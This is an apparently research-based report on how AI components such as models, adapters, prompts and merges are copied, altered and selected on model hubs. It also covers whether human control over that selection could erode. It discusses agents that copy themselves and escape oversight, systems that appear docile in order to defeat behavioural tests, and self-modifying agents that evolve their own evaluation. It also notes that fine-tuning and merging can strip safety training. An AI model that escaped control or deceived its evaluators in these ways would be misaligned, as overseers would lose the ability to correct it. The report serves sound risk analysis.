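# Human oversight of competing, recombining and spreading AI components

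## What evolution needs, and what an AI component is

Natural selection changes a population when some members leave more descendants than others and the descendants resemble their parents. Biologists developed the theory for living things, but writers have applied it to machines since the 1860s, and recent practice in artificial intelligence has made that application less fanciful. Developers now assemble many AI systems from parts that other people made and published. Many people copy these parts, alter them and publish the results, and no single person decides which parts become common. The worry is that some parts could spread because of traits that nobody chose, and that checking any single system would not reveal this.

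This invented example shows how a trait could spread through steps that are each ordinary practice. A company publishes an open-weight model, a language model whose parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone can download, run and alter. A developer outside the company fine-tunes the model, or trains it a little further, on records of customer-service chats. Customers in those records liked agreement, so her version agrees with people somewhat too readily. She publishes it anyway because it handles complaints well. Someone else then combines its parameters with those of a model that writes good code, producing a merged model. A small firm builds the merged model into an agent, a program that carries out tasks such as answering email without a person approving each step. The agent may also agree too readily, but the firm has never heard of the developer who fine-tuned the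 model, and the company that published the original sees none of these changes.

In this report, a component is any part of an AI system that someone can copy and reuse by itself. Components include the parameters in the example, the instructions (the prompt) that the firm gives its agent, the files in which the agent keeps its memories, the tools it uses, and adapters, which are small sets of added parameters that change a model's behaviour and that people share separately. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, give much the same list of what could persist from one version of an agent to the next. The AI ecosystem consists of these components, the systems built from them, the people who exchange them, use them and make them compete, and the platforms where this happens. The most important platforms are model hubs, where people publish, rank and download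 models. Hugging Face is the largest, and Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted about 2.67 million public model repositories there on 28 February 2026.

Reproduction means making a new component or agent that inherits traits from one or more earlier ones, whoever does the copying. In the example, people made every copy, but the stranger's fine-tune still counts as a child of the company's model. A lineage is a component together with everything that descends from it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses a stricter definition that covers only fine-tuning, in which a lineage is a tree with one original model at the root and every other model has exactly one parent. A merged model has two parents, so merging turns the tree into a network. The paper also assumes that no model in the tree is missing. If the stranger had deleted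 her version after the merge, that assumption would fail and it would be much harder to trace how the habit spread.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual test for whether natural selection applies to a population comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, quotes his 1970 wording. Individuals must differ in form, physiology and behaviour, the different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring must be correlated in how much they contribute to future generations. In 1985 Lewontin restated these conditions more abstractly as variation, differential fitness and heredity. Each is necessary, and on his account the three together are sufficient.

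AI components meet all three conditions fairly easily. They vary, since the company's model and the stranger's version behave differently. Differences in reproductive success are harder to count, but their use, at least, is very unequal. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) reports that 0.0015% of the models on Hugging Face account for 95% of all downloads. On heredity, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million Hugging Face models, compared parent models with their children on licence, language and task. In many cases the child kept the parent's trait, and in others it changed, which the study treats as mutation. But these traits are entries on a model's label, and it is harder to tell whether a habit like easy agreement survives fine-tuning and merging.

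Evolution needs a source of new variation as well as copying. Most computer viruses copy themselves at different rates but have no such source, so Boudry and Friederich class them as a marginal case of natural selection.

None of the conditions requires genes, cells, minds or purposes. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that biologists recognised the role of DNA in inheritance only decades after *On the Origin of Species*, so the theory cannot depend on it. Boudry and Friederich agree with him on this, though they disagree with him about nearly everything that follows. Evolution does not need intent either. Hendrycks gives the example of the lancet liver fluke, which infects an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats it and becomes the fluke's next host. The fluke does not plan this; the behaviour evolved because flukes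 with this effect on ants left more offspring.

The analogy with evolution needs care because people who copy AI components have plans. The person who made the merge wanted good code and polite answers. She did not want excessive agreement, and she may not have noticed it. If many people choose as she did, excessive agreement becomes more common even though none of them was trying to select for it. This is unintended selection, meaning selection for a trait that no person responsible for the components chose to favour.

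The conditions are minimal, so the fact that they hold shows little. A population can satisfy them fully or barely, and they do not determine which traits will prevail. They also may not be strictly necessary. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve even if its members never reproduce. In a related argument, Hendrycks counts a model trained from scratch as an heir of earlier models if it reuses their architectures, data or training environments. Whether reproduction is necessary matters little for components that people copy outright.

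### The best-copied variant need not be the best

Fitness here means the number of descendants a variant leaves in its actual environment. In everyday speech the word suggests quality, but a variant of poor quality can leave many descendants.

Kahana and colleagues tested whether users find the best models by evaluating more than 2,000 models from four families. They compared only models that descend from the same ancestor and therefore cost the same to run. The most downloaded models were not the best. In the family of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the popular choice solved 83.2% of a set of school-level maths problems, while a rarely downloaded fine-tune solved 96.0%. In the Mistral-7B family, the corresponding scores were 40.6% and 80.7%. Over 90% of the neglected models had no documentation of their particular strength, so users had no indication of it. Most people seem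 to choose the official version without looking further.

Wu and colleagues compared the most popular tenth of 66,909 models with the least popular four fifths and found that the popular ones had longer descriptions, more code examples and more links to papers and source code. This is an association, and popularity may partly explain the better documentation, since a popular model gives its maker a reason to write more. The hub also lets users sort by downloads, so models near the top of the list are easier to find and more likely to serve as someone's starting point. An early lead in downloads could therefore grow regardless of the model's merits.

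Download counts are an imperfect measure of how many descendants a model has, because many people download a model only to run it, and automated software accounts for some of the downloads. A high test score doesn't guarantee quality either, since a fine-tune can do well on a maths test simply by having trained on similar problems. Even so, gaps this large are hard to reconcile with the idea that better models are copied more.

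### Training, choosing and spreading

People use the word "evolve" for three different processes in AI, and arguments about the subject go wrong when they slide between them.

In training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters so that its outputs score better. This changes a single model, which has no descendants or rivals. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* quotes the researcher Eric Drexler as saying that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on "whole systems facing survival pressures". A developer can also select among versions, for example by training five, testing them and releasing one. She knows her criterion and can change it tomorrow, and over many rounds her work resembles a breeder's. A population of components changes when a trait becomes more common across the ecosystem because people or programs copy the components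 that have it more than those that don't. This can happen without anybody looking at the population as a whole.

The Price equation, a general formula for the change of a trait between generations, keeps these apart. It contains no reference to genetics, which is why Hendrycks relies on it. In plain notation:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × d) / W

Here z is a model's value for the trait, w is the number of its descendants, W is the average of w across the population, and d is the average difference between a model's descendants and the model. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when models with more of the trait also leave more descendants. E is the average over all parent models.

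If two of ten models flatter their users, and each flatterer leaves six descendants while each of the other eight leaves one, the new generation has twenty models, twelve of them descended from flatterers. If all the children take after their parents, the share of flatterers rises from 20% to 60%, though nobody trained any model to flatter more. The covariance term measures this rise. W is 2 and the covariance is 0.8, so the term is 0.4. If fine-tuning then happens to remove the habit from three of the twelve, the second term is −0.15 and the share ends at 45%. The first term adds up many decisions about what to copy, of which a single developer's choice is one. Changes that training makes between parent and child belong in the second term.

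The equation measures the change but doesn't identify its cause. Users may have liked the flattery. The two components that flatter may also have had the clearest instructions, so that the flattery was copied along with them. Or a well-known programmer might have happened to pick those two, in which case the change is drift, which is change due to chance in which components get copied. Chance is a serious possibility here because only two components carried the trait.

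### Where the worry comes from

In 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, the English novelist Samuel Butler published a letter, "Darwin among the Machines", in a New Zealand newspaper. He predicted that machines would "hold the real supremacy over the world" and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people. Boudry and Friederich note that many early predictions of this kind assumed that evolution progresses towards perfection, with machines as the next step. Modern evolutionary theory no longer makes that assumption.

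Hendrycks, writing for the Center for AI Safety, revived the idea in 2023 and gave it a firmer basis in Lewontin's conditions. He argues that competition among companies and militaries will let natural selection shape AI agents, and that it will tend to favour selfish agents, meaning ones that further their own propagation at others' expense. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that AI development looks more like domestication, because people select for traits they want, and that selfishness would follow only if AI systems came to reproduce without human supervision. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, may soon emerge.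 They also argued that a "breeder" scenario under human control could give way to an "ecosystem" scenario in which that control erodes.

The two camps are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts that blind evolution of AI in the wild would be dangerous but disputes that it is near. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say the self-copying seen in AI systems so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution", though they think it opens the way to evolution.

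Much of the debate on AI risk focuses on artificial general intelligence, the point at which AI matches people across all cognitive tasks. Müller and colleagues also think that danger could come well before then. They call the threshold arbitrary and suggest that a more critical milestone may be the point at which evolving AI is complex enough for evolution to build further complexity on it. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which is extremely simple and has no intelligence, yet has evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects.

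The virus example shows that manipulation needs no intelligence, but it is a weaker guide to how AI components will evolve. The virus acquired its effect on mammals over very many generations in which no one controlled its copying, whereas the components in the opening example spread only when a person decided to copy them. Boudry likewise says that a drive for dominance would need either deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. Milder unwanted traits, such as agreeing too easily, might need far fewer generations.

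The biology leaves three questions that we can answer only with facts about AI. Who controls the reproduction of components, and could they lose that control? Which changes in the population escape human oversight? And what measurements could distinguish unintended selection from deliberate choice or chance?

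## Selection under human control and selection outside it

The two camps use nearly the same terms to describe the control of reproduction. In their April 2026 paper *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a breeder scenario, in which "humans impose fitness criteria and control reproduction", from an ecosystem scenario, in which "selection arises from open environments and control erodes". In a passage that Boudry quotes, they describe the ecosystem scenario's fitness functions as "emergent, rather than human-determined". A fitness function is the rule, written down or not, that relates a variant's traits to the number of descendants it leaves.

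Genetic algorithms, a technique from the 1960s, are an example of breeding, or selection under human control. A program varies candidate solutions to a problem, scores them and makes new ones from the best. AI developers now use similar methods to search for better prompts and models. Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is an example of selection outside human control.

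Each definition combines the question of who sets the criterion of success with the question of who decides what gets copied. A dog breeder does both when she aims for calm dogs and picks which ones mate. Someone who runs a genetic algorithm sets the criterion but lets a program do the copying. People can also make every copy themselves without any of them having set the standard by which the population as a whole is changing.

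Boudry equates the two scenarios with domestication and going feral, a distinction he had drawn earlier with Friederich. The match is imperfect because the earlier distinction depends only on reproduction. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. They note that the house cat is only partly domesticated by this test, since most cats choose their own mates.

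### Degrees of being Darwinian

AI components meet Lewontin's conditions, but those conditions only sort populations into those that qualify and those that don't. To make finer distinctions, Boudry and Friederich use the "Darwinian space" that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 2009. Each dimension of the space is a respect in which an evolving population can be more or less like a textbook case of natural selection.

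One dimension is the fidelity of copying. Copying must introduce some errors for new variation to appear, but few enough that children still resemble their parents. Another is the smoothness of the fitness landscape. On a smooth landscape, a small change in a variant makes a small change in its success, so a lineage can improve step by step. A third is how far success depends on a variant's own features rather than on luck. Godfrey-Smith also counts reproductive specialisation, as in animals, where only eggs and sperm pass on genes. Most animals are close to the textbook case. Empires are far from it because they have no clear moment of reproduction, even though some grow faster than others as a result of their traits.

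AI components occupy different positions in this space. Digital copying is close to perfect, whereas DNA copying makes about one error per 100,000 letters before repair removes nearly all of them. Boudry and Friederich leave open whether copying errors or designers will supply most of the variation in AI. Designers must supply most of it in the models that people publish today, because fine-tuning is deliberate. A variant's success on model hubs depends only weakly on its own features, given the gap that Kahana and colleagues found between how good a model is and how many people download it.

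Boudry and Friederich also argue that natural selection "loses traction" when developers share improvements across lineages, because ancestry no longer forms a clear tree. This seems too strong. Bacteria routinely pass genes between lineages, and antibiotic resistance spreads partly by that route. Such sharing makes it harder to tell which whole organisms are outcompeting others, but a single gene can still spread, and so can a single adapter or prompt.

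Boudry and Friederich put most weight on how far intelligent agents direct the evolutionary process. Designers can choose which variations to try and which results to keep, and Boudry and Friederich think the second choice has the larger effect. This is central to their case against Hendrycks. He needs only Lewontin's minimal conditions to show that selection will act on AI, and breeding meets those conditions too, but his conclusion that selfish agents will prevail requires blind selection. Hendrycks defends ignoring the difference between breeding and blind selection by saying that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but argue that it does affect which traits will spread. For example, owners have often killed dogs that attacked people or kept them from breeding, and this selection made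 dogs meek even though it was as severe as much of the selection in the wild.

The argument blocks an inference but offers little reassurance, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. Some breeders deliberately produced vicious dogs, and an army that selects AI systems for lethality would likewise have a domesticated population in this technical sense. Boudry and Friederich add that AI systems that understand their own situation might escape human control and then direct their own evolution by explicit criteria. This possibility does not fit clearly into either scenario, because humans would control neither the criteria nor the copying, yet the selection would not be blind.

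### A laboratory, a self-editing program and a runaway agent

The simplest case of selection under human control is a laboratory that trains several versions of a model, tests them and releases one, because the laboratory writes the tests and decides what to copy. As Boudry and Friederich put it, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself and competing in the wild. But the laboratory's criterion is only partly its own, since customers and rivals influence which tests it cares about. Müller and colleagues observe that markets can select for an early release over a safe one. The laboratory can still refuse to follow the market, though this puts it at a disadvantage.

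The Darwin Gödel Machine is a harder case, and both sides cite it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a program that breeds coding agents. It begins with one agent, made of Python code around a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The language model itself does not change. In each round, the program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, producing a child. The program tests the child on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

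The chance that an agent becomes a parent is proportional to this weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here a is the share of test tasks the agent solves, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor rises steeply around a score of 50%, and the second shrinks with each such child. A childless agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves a fifth of them (0.047). Once the better agent has nine children that can still edit code, its weight falls to 0.05, nearly the same as the weaker agent's. The designers included the second factor so that the search would keep exploring. On a model hub, success may well have the opposite effect, since a popular model is easier to find and so attracts more copying.

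After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairs to existing Python software, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had gained more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and had begun making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best. These changes also helped with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but how much they helped depended heavily on the benchmark. With that model, the evolved code solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original code, while the gain on Polyglot was barely one percentage point.

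Ordinary variation and selection account for most of this improvement, rather than agents getting better at rewriting themselves. In a control run, Zhang and colleagues let agents descend from one another as before but had the original agent make every modification, and the run still reached 39.0% on SWE-bench. Performance was lower, at 23.0%, when they discarded the archive and always built on the latest working agent.

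Müller and colleagues present the machine as a sign that AI development is "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that people chose the benchmarks, and that success on them largely determines which agents have offspring. He is right about the criterion, since the agents could not alter the tests, the archive or the rule for picking parents. But no person approved any particular copy, so people controlled reproduction only by writing the rule in advance. A human criterion also does not determine every trait that agents pass on. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that if the benchmarks leave out safety, the loop "could amplify misalignment over successive generations". They saw no harmful behaviour, and they ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits. The archive also records every parent and every change. No one has such a record for the merged model in the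 opening example, although a person made each of its ancestors.

Later systems of this kind let the program control more of the process. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the procedure for generating improvements editable too. The rule for choosing parents stayed fixed in their main experiments, but they also report preliminary tests in which the system could change it. They accept that a fully self-referential system could also change its own evaluation, and people would then no longer control the selection criterion. The designers of another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, still control the criterion but apply it to something different. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the machine guides its search by a measure taken over a clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

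The last of these cases is an agent that launches altered copies of itself. Suppose its operator asks it to rent computing power and start copies with varied prompts, and she plans to keep whichever copies earn the most. She no longer decides on each copy but still sets the criterion for selection, much as the designers of the Darwin Gödel Machine did. If she then loses interest, the copies that persist will be those that cover their costs or escape notice, and nobody chose either standard. Boudry and Friederich would call this going feral, and the varied prompts supply the variation that natural selection needs. The software is the same before and after she loses interest, so nobody could tell from the code alone whether she was still selecting the copies.

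### Many people, each deciding what to copy

People on a model hub decide what to download, fine-tune and merge, but they have different aims, and no one sets a selection criterion for the whole population. This many-breeder case fits neither scenario well, and the two sides interpret it in opposite ways.

In the passages Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues object that he and Friederich assume centralised control. They say that where variants are easy to copy and modify, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which ones succeed, the process looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". They also point out that selection continues after release. A company may select for docility, but a platform may later select for engagement or virality, and an adversary for offensive capability, so traits that the company bred out could return.

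Boudry argues that selection by many people acting separately is still human selection. Thousands of people produced dog breeds and medieval crop varieties without a central programme. He thinks that varied selection criteria make AI less likely to converge on one type, such as a selfish and dominating one, just as breeders took dogs in many directions. Adversaries who select models for attacking computers are also breeding them for a trait they value. The resulting harm comes from human intentions, as it does when a tobacco company designs a cigarette to be addictive.

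Boudry has the stronger argument about adversaries. A criminal who tests fifty model variants and keeps the one that best evades a filter knows what he is selecting for. This is a bad outcome of the breeder scenario and does not support the ecosystem scenario, although a population of his models might later escape his control.

Boudry describes the decisions behind crops and dogs as "often unconscious", which is a problem for his own view. Darwin separated methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a goal, from unconscious selection, in which people simply keep the animals or plants they like best and alter the breed without meaning to. Boudry and Friederich note that Darwin used unconscious selection as a bridge to natural selection, which suggests that it belongs somewhere between their two categories. People control the copying, but it is much less clear that they set the criterion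 for selection.

In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) reject the sharp division between artificial and natural selection, which they trace to Darwin's use of breeding as an analogy. Measurements of ancient grain suggest that large grain evolved because seedlings competed with one another in the fields people had made, not because farmers deliberately bred it for higher yields. The ancestors of chickens came to human settlements for the rice, and people did not regularly eat the birds until more than 500 years later. Even today, 76% to 83% of dogs live outside direct human control.

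Lord and colleagues propose to define domestication as evolution in response to an environment that people create, and to call a population domestic when it cannot sustain itself anywhere else. Their proposal is meant for organisms and is one of many. They count 38 distinct definitions for derived terms such as "semidomestic" alone. Applied to AI, their definition would make every component domestic, because all of them run on hardware that people build and power, so the label could not be used to tell who was in control.

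These findings weaken Boudry's step from "people made the choices" to "people chose the result", but they do not refute him outright. They mostly concern how domestic populations began, whereas he has later breeds and varieties in mind, and people did choose many of those for visible traits. The findings also pose a problem for Müller and colleagues. Hundreds of millions of dogs breed without supervision, and populations outside human control have often stayed dependent on people without coming to dominate them. Free-living animals can still be destructive, however, and wild-living pigs cost the United States an estimated $800 million a year.

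Boudry's point about variety also holds only for traits on which people's preferences differ. If half of all developers want blunt models and half want gentle ones, their choices roughly cancel out. But suppose every developer is 5% more likely to reuse a model that tends to agree with her, a preference too slight for her to notice. If copies reliably inherit that tendency, the ratio of agreeable models to others grows by 5% in each round of copying and doubles in about fourteen rounds. Probably few people asked for sycophantic models, yet Boudry himself says that the pressure on AI companies to produce obedient and helpful systems has made those systems annoyingly sycophantic.

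When many breeders each choose which models to copy, aggression and open disobedience should do badly, because people notice these traits and stop copying the models that have them. Traits that people mildly enjoy, fail to notice or cannot test for could do well. A developer who discovers such a trait can stop using the model in her own work, but she has no control over other people's copies.

### Breeding for ability

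Müller and colleagues give another reason to doubt that breeding will keep AI safe. Farmers selected animals and plants for things like milk and grain, which didn't affect people's ability to control the organisms' reproduction. Developers select AI for cognitive capacity, "closing the very gap that enables human control". On this view, a breeder could meet all her own goals and still lose the control that defines the breeder scenario.

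Boudry offers chess as a counterexample. Programmers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and the programs now far surpass the best grandmasters but are no harder to control than before. He argues that a desire for dominance does not arise as a by-product of intelligence.

In their joint paper, Boudry and Friederich call a chess program's goal "myopic" and point out that the program understands nothing about itself, its training or its effects on the world. They also expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that do understand these things, because those systems will be more powerful. Chess programs therefore show that a narrow skill can grow without limit while humans keep control, but they are poor evidence about agents that write software, use networks and know they are being tested.

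Part of the disagreement arises because Boudry writes about motives, while Müller and colleagues write mainly about abilities. A system can become able to evade control without acquiring any wish to do so. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a concrete example of the link Müller and colleagues fear, because its agents were selected for programming skill and used the same skill to produce their own offspring. They remained under control because they could not edit the tests or the rule for choosing parents.

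The livestock comparison also has a weakness, because people very successfully bred dogs for docility, a trait that bears directly on control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, acknowledges that thousands of years of breeding made domestic animals more controllable. Breeders can therefore improve controllability if they can see it, so the important question for AI is whether developers can see how controllable a system is.

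Müller and colleagues doubt it, for reasons that have little to do with evolution. As systems become more complex, evaluation has to be "phenotypic", which means testers observe a system's behaviour because they cannot infer its tendencies from its parameters. Behavioural tests miss rare failures. If an agent fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, 10,000 trials will reveal no failure about nine times out of ten. If copies of that agent then carry out ten million tasks, they can be expected to fail about a hundred times. Dog breeders can miss rare failures too, but one bad dog does limited damage, and its littermates are not exact copies.

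Deception would make the tests even less reliable. Boudry and Friederich concede that a selfish agent that understood its situation would try to subvert its domestication by appearing docile, but they object that this presupposes the selfishness that selection is supposed to explain. The objection works against Hendrycks's argument, which requires selection to produce selfishness. It does not work against the weaker claim in the reply by Müller and colleagues, that deception gives a system leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training. Boudry doubts that current language models deceive in any strict sense. He thinks they continue whatever story the prompt sets up, and that laboratories select against the behaviour when they see it. However, this selection works only on deception that someone detects.

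### How near is the ecosystem scenario?

By 2026 the dispute was mostly about timing. Boudry answered the April paper in the Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and in a letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* titled "Domesticated, not feral". The letter called the assessment of how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime "overstated", but in his longer reply he finds it plausible that some AI systems are bound to go feral eventually, whether through an accidental release or because someone wants them to.

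Müller and colleagues responded on 2 July. They pointed to tests in which AI systems had copied themselves, and argued that stakes this high justify acting before anyone is certain of the danger. They did not estimate the timescale, saying that any speculation about it calls for "restrained confidence" because companies disclose little about AI development and self-accelerating processes can take off suddenly. They also claimed that their intuition and Hendrycks's had converged on the need for immediate regulation. This is an odd argument, since they say in the title of their reply that the threat is too grave to leave to intuition. The two intuitions are also not fully independent, because their paper draws on Hendrycks's.

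The sharpest exchange was about a comparison with the Covid-19 pandemic. The April paper had warned of a "Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry took this to mean that AI was on the verge of a similar outbreak, and he objected to the biological comparison. The coronavirus came from a lineage that natural selection had been refining for transmission in bats and other animals for a very long time. Even if the virus escaped from a laboratory, he argued, its dangerous features came mostly from the wild. AI has no such history because it has been under domestication from the start.

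Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread them. They agree that the virus evolved in an ecosystem scenario before it reached humans, and they say that evolvable AI "may just be at the first steps". They intended the comparison to be about foresight. Before the pandemic, scientists knew every conceivable route by which a new disease could jump from animals to people, and stricter regulation could have constrained those routes.

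This reading makes the comparison more defensible, but the comparison no longer supports the claim that the danger is close. Knowing in advance how a disaster could happen is a reason to guard against it, but is little help in predicting when it will happen. Boudry's point about history still holds after the correction, at least for complex traits such as a drive for dominance, but it is weaker for simpler traits. A variant that copies itself slightly faster, or that people delete slightly less often, could become more common within a few generations of the start of uncontrolled copying.

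Neither side has proposed a measurement that would settle the matter. In a letter to the same journal, published on 10 July, Rana and Singh call the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but say that regulators cannot apply it without thresholds. They propose that assessors check five things: whether a system can create new instances of itself; whether its prompts, memories or code persist in a form that later versions inherit; whether anything varies them; whether rewards, markets or other pressures select among the variants; and what access the system has to outside networks, computers or institutions.

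The cases above suggest a gap in this list. The five properties can establish that an evolutionary loop exists, but an assessor would still have to find out who, if anyone, sets the standard of success and who can stop the copying. The Darwin Gödel Machine has the first four properties in full, since its whole purpose is to produce, vary and select agents, and it scores lower on the fifth only because it is isolated. Yet people set its selection criterion, and its archive lets them trace every change. A model hub might look less alarming because people do most of the copying, even though nobody there controls the criterion or holds a complete record of descent.

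## How AI components are copied, altered and combined

A model hub's record of which components were made from which is incomplete, partly because it registers only some of the ways people make new components from old ones. These methods also differ in what they pass on. Fine-tuning starts with a model's existing parameters and adjusts them slightly, while training a separate model on the old one's answers copies none of its parameters. Whether a habit such as agreeing too easily can spread, and whether anyone could trace it, depends on the method used.

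### Copies of a single model

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg trace 146 descendants of Granite 3.1, an open-weight language model from IBM, on Hugging Face over five generations. Eighteen are direct descendants, of which five are fine-tunes and thirteen are quantizations, copies that store the parameters less precisely. Only two of these, both fine-tunes, have descendants of their own.

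To fine-tune a model, a developer copies every parameter and then trains the copy on new examples, which shifts many parameters by small amounts. The copy keeps whatever the training doesn't disturb, so a model fine-tuned on customer-service chats can usually still write code. The training can also have effects the developer didn't intend. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests even when the training data were harmless. Anyone who builds on such a model starts from the weakened version.

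Quantization stores a model's parameters in fewer bits, which changes them in ways that nobody designs in detail. A model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so the program has to round. The rounding errors are the closest thing in this field to copying errors in DNA, though the same procedure makes the same errors every time. People mostly make quantized copies to run them, and Laufer and colleagues found that these copies were far less likely than fine-tunes to have descendants. A quantized model could therefore have a million users but no descendants, which would make its fitness zero.

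An adapter contains only the alteration. In the most common design, the adapter leaves a large table of parameters W as it is and adds the product of two thin tables to it:

new W = W + B × A

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, together they hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A file of that size is easy to share. A user can also detach an adapter, but she can't undo a fine-tune unless she has the original model. An adapter works properly only with the model it was trained on or close relatives of that model. Because people can move an adapter between these models, a trait in it can spread without the rest of the model in which the trait first appeared.

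### Merging

Merging needs no further training, which makes it very cheap. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, set out the two basic formulas. The simpler one is a weighted average of each parameter in model A with the corresponding parameter in model B:

merged = λ × A + (1 − λ) × B

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much A contributes. The other formula begins with the base model from which both parents descend, and adds the changes that each parent's fine-tuning made:

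merged = base + λ₁ × (A − base) + λ₂ × (B − base)

The two weights no longer have to add up to 1, so the child can inherit both sets of changes in full. An imaginary model with three parameters is enough to show the difference. Suppose A is the fine-tune that handles complaints and B is the one that writes code.

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 | 5 | 1 |
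| A (complaints) | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| B (code) | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Average, λ = 0.5 | 3 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Base plus both changes, weights of 1 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| TIES | 4 | 8 | 3 |

Averaging halves A's change to parameter 1 and B's change to parameter 2, while adding both changes to the base preserves them. The parents change parameter 3 in opposite directions, A by −1 and B by +2, so the sum, +1, matches neither. To resolve such conflicts, TIES (last row) discards each parent's smallest changes (here, only the zeros), picks the direction with the larger total change for each parameter, and averages only the changes in that direction. The child therefore takes B's value for parameter 3 and loses A's change.

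Another method, DARE, deletes a share of each parent's changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it deletes 90% of them, it multiplies the remaining changes by ten. Two merges of the same parents with the same settings can therefore differ, because the child receives a random selection of the changes.

All these methods need parent models that descend from the same base model, since otherwise the parameters in corresponding positions have unrelated functions. Hobbyists avoid this requirement by stacking layers from different models, so that text passes through some layers of one model and then some of another. They call this frankenmerging. Akiba and colleagues remark that almost everyone who does this uses much the same recipe. Recipes are therefore also components that people copy, with little experimentation.

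Laufer and colleagues found that merges are much rarer on Hugging Face than other kinds of descendant, but some have been prominent. Akiba and colleagues report that for some time the most popular versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, were merges made by enthusiasts rather than the original model or its fine-tunes. In early 2024, merges also dominated the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open language models.

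The formulas describe parameters, and nobody can tell from them how a merged model will behave. Halving the change that made a model flatter its users need not halve the flattery. The effect on safety training is also uncertain, and the evidence is mixed. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, found that popular merging methods can pass on one parent's unsafe behaviour along with its skills, and that merges stay safer when the person choosing the weights treats safety as one of the abilities to preserve. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, isolated the parameter change that corresponds to safety training and added it to models that had lost some of theirs, which restored much of it. A merge can therefore keep, lose or even recover safety training, and a maker who looks only at scores for code or maths will not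 learn which has happened.

### Breeding merges to a score

Choosing the weights by hand takes a lot of trial and error, so Akiba and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI used an evolutionary algorithm instead. The algorithm proposes a batch of recipes, each with its own weights for every layer. A program follows each recipe to build a merged model, leaving the parent models unchanged. It scores the merged models on a task the researchers have picked, then generates the next batch of recipes by making them similar to the ones that scored better.

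They also let the algorithm search for ways to stack layers. Two models of 32 layers each and a path of 60 steps give about 10^109 possible paths, far too many to search. So they kept the layers in their usual order, repeated the whole sequence a few times, and had the algorithm decide only whether to include or skip each layer.

Akiba and colleagues combined models that were good at either Japanese or maths into one that solves maths problems in Japanese. It has seven billion parameters and did better on Japanese benchmarks than some earlier Japanese models with seventy billion. They were surprised that it also did well on tasks for which they had not optimised it. They used a score to select recipes for combining models, and the resulting model had abilities that the score did not measure. A model could acquire unwanted habits in the same way.

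*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025), also from Sakana AI, brought the method closer to sexual reproduction. The program keeps an archive of models, picks two as parents, and cuts both parents' lists of parameters at a random point. The child's parameters are closer to one parent's before the cut and closer to the other's after it. The child joins the archive if it outperforms the worst model there.

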